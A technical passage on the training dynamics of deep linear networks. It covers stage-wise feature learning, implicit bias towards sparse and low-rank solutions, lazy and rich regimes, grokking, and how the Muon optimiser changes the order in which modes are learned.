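At depth 3, each feature has three equal weights z, which start at 0.1 and follow dz/dt = z²(s − z³). While z is small, this is almost dz/dt = sz², so 1/z falls at a steady rate of s. For the strong feature to reach half its target, 1/z has to fall from 10 to 1.26. That would take 8.74 units of time at a steady rate, and the shrinking error adds another 0.40. In the same time, the weak feature's 1/z falls about half as far, from 10 to 5.45. Its weights grow from 0.1 to 0.183 and their product from 0.001 to 0.0062, which is 1.2% of its target.

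A twofold difference in strength has therefore become a 17-fold difference in the end-to-end weights at depth 2 and an 81-fold difference at depth 3. The stronger signal gives its feature slightly larger weights, and the feedback between layers widens the gap until that feature nears its target.

Smaller starting weights give the strong feature's lead more time to widen. If both features start at c = 0.000001, then when the strong feature is half learned, the weak one has reached only 0.2% of its target at depth 2 and 0.0016% at depth 3.

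At depth 3, the loss falls in two steps. It drops from 0.62 to about 0.12 as the model learns the strong feature, and is still close to there at t = 12. It falls to zero only when the model learns the weak feature.

### What sets the order

In a two-layer model, the learned weight c for a feature with variance v and target weight w* follows dc/dt = 2vc(w* − c), so its early growth depends on the product vw*. Nam and colleagues point out that, for uncorrelated inputs, this product equals the feature's correlation with the target, s. In the shallow model, c follows dc/dt = v(w* − c), so the fraction of the target weight learned by a given time depends only on the variance.

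The two models can therefore learn the same features in opposite orders. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and target weight 3, and another has variance 2 and target weight 1. The shallow model gets halfway on the second feature at t = 0.35 and on the first at t = 0.69. A two-layer model starting at 0.001 gets halfway on the first at t = 1.33 and on the second at t = 1.73, because the features' strengths (variance times target weight) are 3 and 2.

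A feature's signal strength depends on its variance, and therefore on its unit of measurement. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and divides its target weight by 100, so its signal strength rises 100-fold. Whitening removes this dependence on units.

A network with full weight matrices can also combine inputs. In the plant example, a deep network first learns the sum of sun and water, which has a strength of 3, and later their difference, which has a strength of 1.

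### When the strengths are close

If the weak feature's strength is 0.9 instead of 0.5, a depth-2 model has learned 36% of it by the time the strong feature is half learned, and a depth-3 model has learned 16%. The stages overlap, and separating them requires smaller starting weights.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) calculates how small the starting value of c must be for learning to be stage-wise, meaning that at some moment the stronger mode has nearly reached its target while the weaker one has barely moved. The table shows the largest starting value that meets this condition when the limits are set at 90% and 10% and the weaker mode has a target of 1.

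| Ratio of strengths | Largest start at depth 2 | Largest start at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000075 | 0.0044 |
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.00009 |

These figures come from solving the equations exactly, and they fall within the bounds Gissin and colleagues proved. For a ratio of r, their bounds require a starting value that is exponentially small in 1/(r − 1) at depth 2. At a depth N of 3 or more, the starting value only has to be about as small as (r − 1)^(N/(N − 2)). The exponent is 3 at depth 3 and 2 at depth 4, and it approaches 1 as layers are added.

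At depth 2, both modes grow exponentially, so when the strong one has grown by a factor F, the weak one has grown by F^(1/r). If r = 1.1 and F is 10²⁰, the weak mode has still grown by about 10¹⁸, and the strong mode has grown only 66 times as much. At depth 3, the reciprocal of each mode's weight, 1/z, falls at a steady rate. When the strong mode's 1/z gets close to zero, the weak mode's 1/z has fallen only 1/r as far, so its c has grown by a factor of about (r/(r − 1))³, however small it was at the start. For r = 2 that factor is 8, so the weak mode stays negligible if it starts well below an eighth of its target.

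For a ratio of 1.1, the individual weights would have to start below 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at depth 2 but only below 0.045 at depth 3. Gissin and colleagues conclude that stage-wise learning is possible at depth 2 but difficult to see in practice. They prove that the exponential requirement at depth 2 also holds for ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

### Stopping early selects features

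In the three-layer example with strengths 1 and 0.5, the strong feature is at least 90% learned from t = 10.0, and the weak one stays below 10% until t = 14.8. If training stops in this window, the model depends mostly on the strong feature, even though training includes no explicit feature selection. The two-layer model has no such window from the same start, because the weak feature passes 10% at t = 4.02, before the strong one reaches 90% at t = 4.55. With features of equal variance, stopping the shallow model early shrinks both weights by the same proportion. When early stopping does select features, it keeps those with the strongest signal, which may not be the most useful ones for new data.

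Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, calculated such windows for matrices. They studied a two-layer factorisation W = UUᵀ, in which one layer is the transpose of the other, trained to match a symmetric target Y with no negative eigenvalues. The end-to-end matrix follows

dW/dt = WY + YW − 2W²

This is a matrix Riccati equation, which has a known exact solution from any starting point. Suppose U starts aligned with Y, and α measures the size of the starting W. The network then approximates the k strongest modes and little else from about time (1/2s_k) ln(C/α) until time (1/2s_{k+1}) ln(c/α), where C and c depend on the tolerance and the shape of the starting matrix.

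The plant example fits this setting because its target matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), is symmetric. Its best rank-one approximation has 1.5 in every entry, so it predicts both height and leaf area as 1.5 times the sum of sun and water. If W starts as 0.001 times the identity matrix, the formula guarantees that W is within 0.1 of this approximation from t = 1.90 to t = 2.30. If W starts as 0.000001 times the identity, the guarantee holds from t = 3.05 to t = 5.76. After that, the network learns the second mode and W approaches the full target. Min and Vidal obtain similar results for starts that are not aligned with the target.

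Noise in the target could destroy the window by shifting the strengths. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, analysed this case for gradient descent with steps of ordinary size. They add a random symmetric matrix E to a symmetric target. A standard inequality shows that no eigenvalue can then move by more than the largest singular value of E. In the plant example, noise of size 0.2 leaves the first strength at 2.8 or more and the second at 1.2 or less, so they stay well separated.

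Wang and Chou measure complexity by the effective rank, which is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one. It is 1.33 for strengths of 3 and 1, and 1 for a single mode. They proved that if the noise is small enough, the network still passes through a period when its effective rank is close to that of the best low-rank approximation of the clean target. The noise shifts the start and end of this period by a bounded amount. Even without noise, their guarantee for two-layer networks requires a gap between the last mode to keep and the next one, a small learning rate and a small initialization. The largest permitted initialization shrinks exponentially as the gap closes, as in the two-layer result of Gissin and colleagues.

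The same mechanism can remove noise if training stops early. Suppose the clean target has one mode of strength 3 and the noise adds another of strength 0.2. With both modes starting at 0.001, a two-layer network learns half of the first by t = 1.33 and half of the second by t = 13.2. If training continues, the network fits the noise too. *Compressive Sensing* (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026), a review of sparse recovery and its links to deep learning, warns that there may be no suitable time to stop if the gaps between strengths are too small.

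### When the order becomes a permanent choice

In all these examples, the data determine the best weights, so the order of learning has only a temporary effect. Every mode with a positive strength reaches its target if training runs long enough. With too little data, many different weights fit perfectly, and training can end before the model has learned the weaker features at all.

Any weights with c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 1 fit a single training example with inputs x = (1, 0.5) and a target of 1. The shallow model starts at zero, moves in the direction (1, 0.5) and stops at (0.8, 0.4). A diagonal network, whose layers are diagonal matrices, gives each input its own product of weights. If both products start at 0.001, training ends at (0.984, 0.031) with two layers and at (0.997, 0.006) with three. In both cases, the second product stops growing far below the shallow model's 0.4 because the error has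 reached zero.

The total signal a feature receives during training determines whether it ends up with a sizeable weight. Let A be the running total over time of a feature's correlation with the remaining error. At depth 2, the feature's end-to-end weight is c₀e^(2A), which stays tiny until A nears ½ ln(1/c₀). At depth 3, 1/z equals 1/z₀ − A, so the weight stays tiny until A nears 1/z₀. As the initial weights shrink towards zero, only the features whose totals tie for the highest value end up with sizeable weights, and all others stay near zero. In the example, the second feature's total is always half the first's.

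The same tie condition identifies the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising this norm tends to give sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. The shallow model, starting from zero, instead minimises the sum of squared weights, which usually spreads the weight over many features.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived the exact penalty that a diagonal network minimises for every starting size. Their network subtracts one set of products from another, so that weights can be negative and the model can start at exactly zero without getting stuck. When the individual weights at depth 2 all start at α, the final end-to-end weights β minimise the sum of α²q(β_i/α²) over all features, where

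q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α gives a penalty on squared weights. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|. The logarithm varies slowly, so a small α gives almost the ℓ1 norm.

As the starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient flow approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm at every depth from 2 upwards. Woodworth and colleagues found this surprising because an explicit penalty on the squared weights of every layer favours sparse solutions more strongly as layers are added. At depth N, that penalty amounts to a penalty on |β| raised to the power 2/N. Under gradient flow, depth changes only how quickly the solution approaches the ℓ1 limit as the starting weights get smaller.

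Chou and colleagues present a bound on how far the final ℓ1 norm can exceed the smallest possible one. Suppose there are 100 features, the smallest possible ℓ1 norm is 1, and every end-to-end weight starts at 10⁻⁶. The excess is then at most 50% with two layers and 5.7% with three. To guarantee 5.7% with two layers, the weights would have to start at about 10⁻³⁷.

Sparse solutions help when the true target is sparse. Woodworth and colleagues generated data from a target that depends on only a few of the d inputs. The number of examples needed for an accurate ℓ1 solution grows in proportion to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of d, while the solution with the smallest squared weights needs a number proportional to d. They also found that smaller starting weights improve the solution but take longer to move away from zero.

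### Low-rank matrices

In a network with full matrices, stage-wise learning adds modes to W one at a time. If a few modes are enough to fit the data, W ends up close to low rank, meaning a few large singular values account for almost all of it.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested this on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries. They generated random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, revealed a random subset of the entries, and trained linear networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 to match those entries. The hidden layers had 100 units, so the architecture did not limit the rank. Networks of every depth recovered the matrix well when many entries were revealed, but those of depth 3 and 4 were much more accurate than those of depth 2 when few were revealed.

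The proposed explanation for the difference is the growth law for singular values, under which small ones grow more slowly as layers are added. In the experiments, small singular values barely changed at first, then rose quickly once they passed a certain size. This transition was sharper at depth 3 than at depth 2. The same pattern appeared when the networks were trained on 10,000 film ratings from MovieLens, a public data set.

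A 2026 experiment by Chou and colleagues gives similar results for random measurements of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 2. Such a matrix has 76 degrees of freedom, so 76 is roughly the fewest measurements that could determine it. Networks of depth 3 and 4 recovered the matrix from nearly that few, while those of depth 2 needed considerably more.

### Does training minimise a norm?

The matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that a two-layer network with small enough initial weights and a small enough learning rate reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. If so, we could predict the result of training without following its path. Arora and colleagues argue that no single norm may be enough to predict the result, and that we have to follow how the singular values grow.

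The conjecture holds when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that their order of multiplication doesn't matter. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for two layers, and Arora and colleagues extended it to any depth, assuming that the layers start as small multiples of the identity and that training reaches zero error. The directions of the modes then stay fixed, and the problem reduces to a diagonal network. Chou and colleagues consider the assumption that the matrices commute unrealistic for most applications. At most d independent symmetric d × d matrices can commute with one another, but identifying even a rank-one matrix takes at least 2d − 1 measurements.

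A 2 × 2 example shows how low nuclear norm and low rank can conflict. Suppose we know three entries of a matrix and want to fill in the fourth, x:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The nuclear norm is smallest when the missing entry x is 0.5, where the singular values are 1.5 and 0.5 and add up to 2. The matrix has rank one only at x = 2, where its one nonzero singular value is 2.5. When both layers start as small multiples of the identity, gradient flow ends close to x = 2. The initial error has modes of strength 1.28 and 0.78, so the first grows much sooner. A rank-one matrix can fit all three known entries, so the error disappears while the second mode is still tiny. Small random starts give nearly the same result. However, x = 2 also has the smallest nuclear norm among the solutions with no negative eigenvalues, and Gunasekar and colleagues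 stated their conjecture for matrices of this class.

Training does not always minimise rank either. Suppose we know only that both diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix are 1. A matrix with 1 in every entry fits and has rank one. But if the layers start as multiples of the identity, the off-diagonal entries receive no signal, and training ends at the identity matrix, which has rank two. Both matrices have a nuclear norm of 2. Arora and colleagues use a similar example to rule out a family of alternative penalties that approximate rank more closely than the nuclear norm does. An account based on growth explains this case. The two modes have equal strengths and equal starts, so they grow at the same rate.

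Arora and colleagues compared trained networks with the solution of smallest nuclear norm in matrix completion experiments. With many known entries, the two matched, but the solution of smallest nuclear norm is also the one of lowest rank in that case, so the match doesn't show which of the two quantities training minimizes. With few known entries, the networks had a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than that solution, and the difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2. Smaller starting weights moved the two-layer results towards lower rank but had no visible effect on the deeper ones. This fits Gissin and colleagues' finding that two-layer networks need far smaller starting weights than deeper ones.

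These experiments are evidence against the nuclear norm as a general description and for an account in which modes grow one after another. That account still lacks a general proof. Chou and colleagues report that researchers have proved that gradient descent on two layers, with a small random start, recovers a low-rank matrix from suitable measurements that do not commute. The proof requires a number of measurements that grows with the square of the rank, which may be more than necessary. For three or more layers, the question is still open.

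A theorem that identifies the right norm may still not describe training in practice. In classification, the theorems describe only the direction the weights approach after infinitely long training. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) found in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that diagonal networks show some of the predicted behaviour only when the training loss is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At realistic losses and ordinary starting sizes for the weights, even very small problems gave solutions that matched neither the ℓ2 solution of a model with fixed features nor the sparser solution predicted in the limit.

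## When do the layers stop reinforcing each other?

Stage-wise learning needs layers that start small and roughly equal, so that each can grow with the other. The layers reinforce each other less if one is much larger than the other, or if the starting weights are so large relative to the target that training ends before they change much.

### One large layer and one small one

Take the two-weight model with a = 3, b = 0 and s = 1. The difference a² − b² stays at 9 throughout training, and the product has to reach 1, so the weights end at a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Almost all the movement is in b. The product follows

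dc/dt = √(81 + 4c²) (1 − c)

The square root only rises from 9 to 9.22, so c is close to 1 − e^(−9t) and reaches 90% of its target at t = 0.25. The shallow model takes until t = 2.30, and two equal layers starting at c = 0.001 take until t = 4.55.

This speed comes from the size of a rather than its growth, since freezing a at 3 delays the 90% mark only from 0.253 to 0.256. Learning can therefore be fast with almost no feedback between the layers. By contrast, in the earlier example with two small weights, freezing one of them delayed the halfway point from 3.45 to 690. Tuning each model's learning rate also removes the advantage over the shallow model. At a rate of 1/9, gradient descent moves the weights from (3, 0) to (3, ⅓) and reaches the target in one step, and the shallow model does so in one step at a rate of 1.

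Imbalance also changes the order of learning. Suppose two features have strengths of 1 and 0.5, and each has its own pair of weights, a and b. Both b weights start at 0, and both a weights start at the value in the first column.

| a at the start | a at the end (strong feature) | Time when the strong feature is half learned | Weak feature at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 9% |
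| 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.88 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 3 | 3.02 | 0.08 | 50% |

When a starts larger, it grows by a smaller factor, and the strong feature's lead shrinks. In the last row, the model learns both features at the same relative speed, as a shallow model does.

### Large weights and small targets

Layers of equal size can also learn without much feedback. Nam and colleagues show this with a toy model that has one input, one output and p hidden units. Its end-to-end weight is

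θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_p b_p) / Z

where Z is a fixed constant. Every weight starts at 1 or −1, and the target S is positive. A unit is aligned if its product ab starts at 1, and anti-aligned if it starts at −1. Suppose there are equally many of each, so that θ starts at 0.

Training strengthens the aligned units and weakens the anti-aligned ones. It multiplies each aligned product by a factor γ and divides each anti-aligned product by the same factor. When θ reaches S,

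γ = r + √(1 + r²),  with r = SZ/p

The inverse of r, p/(ZS), is the weight-to-target ratio, which compares the total size of the starting weights with the size of the target.

| Units p | Z | Target S | Weight-to-target ratio | Final aligned product | Final anti-aligned product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 20.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.41 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 100 | 1.01 | −0.99 |
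| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.01 | −0.99 |

With a target of 20, the aligned unit grows 20-fold and the other nearly disappears. The growth also speeds up learning, because the error S − θ shrinks at a rate of 2(a₁² + … + a_p²)/Z², which rises from 4 to 40.

With a target of 0.02, one product grows by 1% and the other shrinks by 1%. The aligned unit responds slightly faster and the anti-aligned unit slightly slower, and the two effects almost cancel. The rate stays at 4, so θ approaches its target exponentially.

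### Lazy and rich regimes

Training is lazy when the network's features barely change, and rich when they change substantially. In the lazy regime, the network stays close to a model that is linear in its weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (gradient of f at w₀) · (w − w₀)

In the linear approximation around the starting weights w₀, the gradient at w₀ acts as a fixed set of features, so the neural tangent kernel stays constant and training amounts to kernel regression. For the model with two weights, a and b, the kernel's strength is a² + b². During training it rises by 2% when the weights start at (3, 0), but about a thousandfold when they start equal with a product of 0.001.

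The last row of the table shows how a very wide network becomes lazy. In the neural tangent kernel limit, Z is √p and p grows without bound. Each weight moves by only about S/(2√p), which is 0.005 with 10,000 units and a target of 1. Each of the 10,000 products then changes by about 0.01, so their sum changes by about 100, and dividing by Z = 100 gives the required change of 1.

Narrow networks can be lazy too. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 result by Chizat and colleagues that if a network's output starts at zero, multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the network lazy, whatever its width. In the toy model, this corresponds to reducing Z.

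Depth can also spread the change across layers. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes a proof by Chizat that if the layers of a residual network start with independent weights, each layer's movement shrinks to zero as the number of layers L grows, and the layer becomes linear in its own weights. The proof applies when the factor that scales each layer's correction shrinks more slowly than 1/L but faster than 1/√L.

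### Exact solutions for unbalanced layers

Kunin and colleagues solved the training equations for a linear network with several inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The first layer is a vector w, the second is a number a, and the end-to-end weights are W = aw. At equal learning rates, training preserves

δ = a² − ‖w‖²

An initialization is called upstream if δ is positive, because the small first layer then learns faster, and downstream if δ is negative. Unequal learning rates have a similar effect, since the general conserved quantity multiplies a² by the first layer's learning rate and ‖w‖² by the second's.

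The imbalance δ changes how strongly the network responds to an error along W and across it. The multiplier is κ = √(δ² + 4‖W‖²) along W and (κ + δ)/2 across it. In the earlier example with W = (0.5, 0) and an error of (1, 1), W changes at the rate (1, 0.5) when the layers are balanced, (4.12, 4.06) when δ = 4, and (4.12, 0.06) when δ = −4.

An upstream network therefore follows almost the same path as the shallow model, only faster. Its kernel hardly changes, so it is lazy. A downstream network quickly adjusts the length of W but turns it slowly. If the best weights have length 1 and δ = −4, the length approaches 1 at a rate of about 4, while the direction initially turns at a rate of about ¼. Training looks lazy until the length settles, and then the kernel changes as W turns. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime.

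The delay arises because the fast-learning layer cannot solve the task alone. In the downstream network, that layer is a single number, which cannot change the direction of W. The same happens in wider networks if the hidden layer is narrower than the input or the output. But if the hidden layer is at least as wide as both, either layer of weights can fit the data while the other stays nearly fixed, and a large imbalance in either direction makes training lazy.

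Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the equations for two full weight matrices. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and a start where

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

Here λ is the imbalance and I is the identity matrix. If the layers start aligned with the data, each mode follows the familiar S-shaped curve as λ approaches zero. For large positive or negative λ, the completed fraction of each mode's change approaches 1 − e^(−|λ|t). This fraction doesn't depend on the signal strength s, so the network learns all modes at the same rate.

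Even in this lazy case, the layer with smaller weights learns the structure of the task. In the example with a = 3 and features of strength 1 and 0.5, the two b weights end at 0.33 and 0.17, while the a weights end at 3.02 and 3.00, so only the b weights reflect the relative strengths of the features. Dominé and colleagues suggest that this structure could become useful if later training rescales the layers.

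They also proved that a network with λ = 0 ends with task-specific features in both layers, whatever the overall size of its starting weights. This result does not cover the toy model, where training can be lazy. In that model, a and b have equal sizes in every unit but start at right angles, so the layers are not balanced as matrices.

An unbalanced network is more sensitive to noise in its weights after training, but it can more easily reverse what it has learned. Random noise raises the expected loss roughly in proportion to a² + b², which is 9.22 for the unbalanced solution and 2 for the balanced one. If the target changes from 1 to −1, two equal positive weights shrink towards the saddle at zero and get stuck, while the weights (3.02, 0.33) only have to move to (3.02, −0.33), without passing near the saddle.

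### Why a large later layer can help a nonlinear network

Many nonlinear networks use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The direction of a unit's weight vector w determines which inputs the unit responds to, so turning w changes the features.

Suppose an error signal of size 1 pushes w sideways. If w has length 0.01 and the output weight a is 3, then w moves at a speed of 3 and turns by 45 degrees in about 0.003 units of time. If w has length 3 and a is 0.01, the same turn would take about 300 units at the starting speed. A small first layer and a large later layer therefore let the features change quickly with very little movement in the weights.

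In the linear network, rotating w barely changes the kernel when a is large, because the kernel depends mainly on a². In the ReLU network, the kernel also depends on which units respond to which inputs. Kunin and colleagues found that feature learning was fastest and test loss was lowest with upstream initializations at a small overall scale. When the first layer was larger, the units kept their directions and training was lazy, at least at first.

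Kunin and colleagues tested the idea on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They enlarged its filters, the weight patterns it applies to patches of an image, from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels to make them easier to inspect. They then divided the starting filter weights by factors between 0.1 and 10. All the networks reached similar training and validation accuracy, but their filters differed in smoothness. They report that smaller starting weights gave smoother filters that looked more like edge detectors. However, in their appendix they label the smoother cases as having a factor below 1, which by their own definition means larger starting weights, so it is unclear which direction is right.

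### How a lazy network can become rich

Weight decay gradually removes an imbalance. If it shrinks every weight at rate λ, a² − b² shrinks at rate 2λ. After the weights in the first example reach (3.02, 0.33), they drift along the curve ab ≈ 1 towards (1, 1). The model fits its target within one unit of time, but with λ = 0.001, a² − b² takes about 2,250 units to fall from 9 to 0.1.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a general version of this result for weak weight decay. Training first follows nearly the same path as it would without weight decay and reaches a set of solutions. At a time of order 1/λ, it starts to drift along that set towards smaller weights. This drift leaves the predictions almost unchanged in the two-weight model, but it can change predictions on new data when many different functions fit the training data.

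Random noise in the targets can also make the layers more equal. Gradient descent steps of ordinary size equalize them slightly as long as some error remains, and the noise prevents the error from staying at zero. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that in wide two-layer linear networks, such noise gradually shrinks the first layer and moves every hidden unit out of the lazy regime.

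### Grokking as a test case

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but improves on new data only much later. Power and colleagues (2022) reported it in networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first fits the data using its initial features and learns better ones later.

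The main example is a two-layer network learning the square of one particular combination of D inputs. Its starting features represent linear functions much more strongly than quadratic ones. With those features fixed, the network would need on the order of D² examples, but if it learns features it may need only on the order of D. Between these limits, the network starts by fitting a linear function, which raises the test loss. Its hidden weights later turn towards the right combination, and the test loss falls.

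To control the delay, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant α. They divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early speed of training the same. A large α raises the weight-to-target ratio and makes the network lazier. As they reduced α, the delay got shorter, and it disappeared at α = 0.0001 for a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and at α = 0.15 for a one-layer transformer learning modular addition.

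With too few examples the network never generalised, and with enough the test loss followed the training loss from the start. Starting features that suited the task poorly delayed generalisation for longer but gave a lower final test loss in the main example, because the network had to learn better ones.

Researchers had earlier attributed grokking to weight decay and shrinking weights. Kumar and colleagues gave a counterexample. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of all possible pairs and ordinary gradient descent without weight decay. The network still grokked while its weights grew.

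Nam and colleagues tested the weight-to-target ratio more broadly, using a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They lowered the ratio by enlarging the targets or by shrinking the inputs, the starting weights or the output. Each change shortened or removed the delay.

Changing the balance between layers also affects grokking. Kunin and colleagues varied the starting size of the embeddings in a one-layer transformer. These weights turn each input symbol into a vector, and they made up less than 6% of the parameters. The team tried five starting sizes and five output scales, and trained each combination from five random starts for up to 30,000 steps. The networks reached 99% training accuracy within tens of steps, but the slower settings took more than 20,000 steps to reach 99% on new data. Small embeddings with a small output scale gave the shortest delay.

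### What the lazy-to-rich account leaves out

These experiments are good evidence that a lazy start can cause grokking, since the researchers could lengthen or remove the delay by changing how lazy the network was. The experiments don't show that every case of grokking has this cause. Kumar and colleagues also don't predict how long the delay will be or exactly how much data grokking requires, and they don't explain the role of adaptive optimisers such as Adam. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) adds that their account doesn't explain why some networks find the right structure quickly and others only after a delay.

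It is unclear what drives feature learning once the network has fitted the data. If the training error is exactly zero, gradient flow without weight decay stops. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, which seems to contradict the main example of Kumar and colleagues. The two groups probably mean different things by fitting the data. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the training loss is low but not zero when the features start to change, so the remaining error can still drive learning.

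Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, show how weight decay can keep some error alive. For a two-layer network without bias terms, trained with the squared loss, the fraction of a mode that remains unlearned after the initial fit is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the suitably scaled weight decay and Λ is the kernel's strength for that mode. With λ = 0.01, the fraction is 2% if Λ = 1 but 50% if Λ = 0.02. The modes that the starting features represent worst keep the largest share of their error, which can then strengthen those features.

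This theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay) when weight decay is weak. Pracher and colleagues found this scaling on modular addition, using an 84 × 90 grid of the two settings for a simple network and a 42 × 45 grid for a transformer. Weight decay that was too strong kept the networks from generalising, or even from fitting the training data. The theory follows a single mode and assumes, without proof, that the mode's remaining error strengthens the kernel in the same direction.

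Matching this formula does not prove that a network is learning features. Pracher and colleagues cite proofs from 2026 that linear models with fixed features can also grok, with the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay. The choice of fixed features also matters. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) reports that adding more structured features reduced accuracy on new data from 100% to near chance, and that it did not recover.

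Other measurements are evidence against a sharp switch between regimes. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three tasks, including addition modulo 113, and studied the final layer separately from the layers before it. They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using the features below the final layer. These features improved gradually from early in training. The final layer adapted faster and fitted the training data before the features were good enough to generalise. In networks like these, feature learning is slow at first, but it starts before the network fits the training data.

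The same analysis weakens the evidence from Kumar and colleagues' MNIST experiment, which used a known example of grokking that relied on unusually large starting weights. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues found that the features in that example got worse early in training, and they attribute the apparent delay to the unusual training set-up and a poorly adjusted final layer. Reducing α still removes the delay, but the example may not involve the same process as grokking in modular arithmetic.

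## Does the favoured feature generalise, and does the optimiser matter?

The signal strength s measures how strongly a feature correlates with the target in the training data, whatever the reason for the correlation. Suppose a hospital with many seriously ill patients uses a scanner that leaves a faint mark on every image. The mark then correlates with illness, and a network may learn it before it learns anything about the disease. Researchers call a feature like this, which predicts the target in training but not elsewhere, a spurious feature or a shortcut.

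A weak correlation is just as ambiguous, since it may be noise or a real pattern that is rare in the data. If it is noise, learning it last and stopping early keeps it out of the model.

Training the same network with an optimiser that lacks the preference for strong features can show how useful that preference is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) makes this comparison with Muon, a recent optimiser that often trains large language models faster than the version of Adam usually used.

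### How Muon changes the order of learning

For each weight matrix, Muon averages the current gradient with earlier ones, as momentum does, and splits the result into singular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. It keeps the directions but sets every nonzero singular value to 1. For example, an update with singular values of 3 and 0.01 ends up with both equal to 1. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iterations. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified form, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and no momentum.

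In an aligned two-layer linear network, each mode has one weight per layer, a and b. Under gradient flow, a grows at the rate b(s − ab). The spectral version discards the size of this rate and keeps only its sign, so while the mode is below its target

da/dt = 1  and  db/dt = 1

Under the spectral version, neither weight's speed depends on the other, which removes the feedback between layers. Starting near zero, the end-to-end weight grows as c = t² and reaches its target s at time √s, so weak modes finish first. Under gradient descent they finish last, because the time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

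In the plant example, the spectral version finishes learning the weaker mode at t = 1 and the stronger one at t = 1.73. At t = 1 both modes have a strength of 1, so W is the identity matrix, which predicts height from sun alone and leaf area from water alone. Gradient descent from small initial weights instead passes close to the rank-one matrix that predicts both height and leaf area from the sum of sun and water.

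In the earlier example with strengths of 1 and 0.5, a two-layer model trained by gradient descent has learned only 6% of the weak feature when the strong one is half learned. Under the spectral version, the same model has learned all of the weak feature by that point.

Dragutinović and colleagues credit the result to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. The result assumes whitened inputs, aligned layers and an initialisation very close to zero. Kang, Yun and colleagues separately proved that the modes grow at equal rates in low-rank matrix factorisation, in *Uniform Spectral Growth under Factor-wise Muon Orthogonalization in Matrix Factorization and LoRA*.

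Equal steps cause overshooting near the solution. Once a mode is almost learned, its gradient is tiny, but the spectral version still takes a full-size step. In simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues, the learned modes kept oscillating around their targets, even with momentum.

### Structure that several tasks share

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences on a routing task, which Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen introduced in 2022 as a toy model of a network that handles text, images and sound. The task has seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network has to turn each number into a particular output vector, which is the same for every domain. The network is linear, with a separate encoder for each input domain, a separate decoder for each output domain, and one hidden layer, a 64 × 64 matrix, that they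 all share.

Training pairs each input domain with only two output domains, so it covers 14 of the 49 possible pairings. The hidden layer is large enough to memorise those 14 separately. To get the other 35 right, the network has to translate every input code into a shared one.

Both optimisers reduced the training error to almost zero. The network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, also gave the right outputs for pairings it had not seen. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, one direction for each number. The network trained by spectral gradient descent did poorly on the unseen pairings, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

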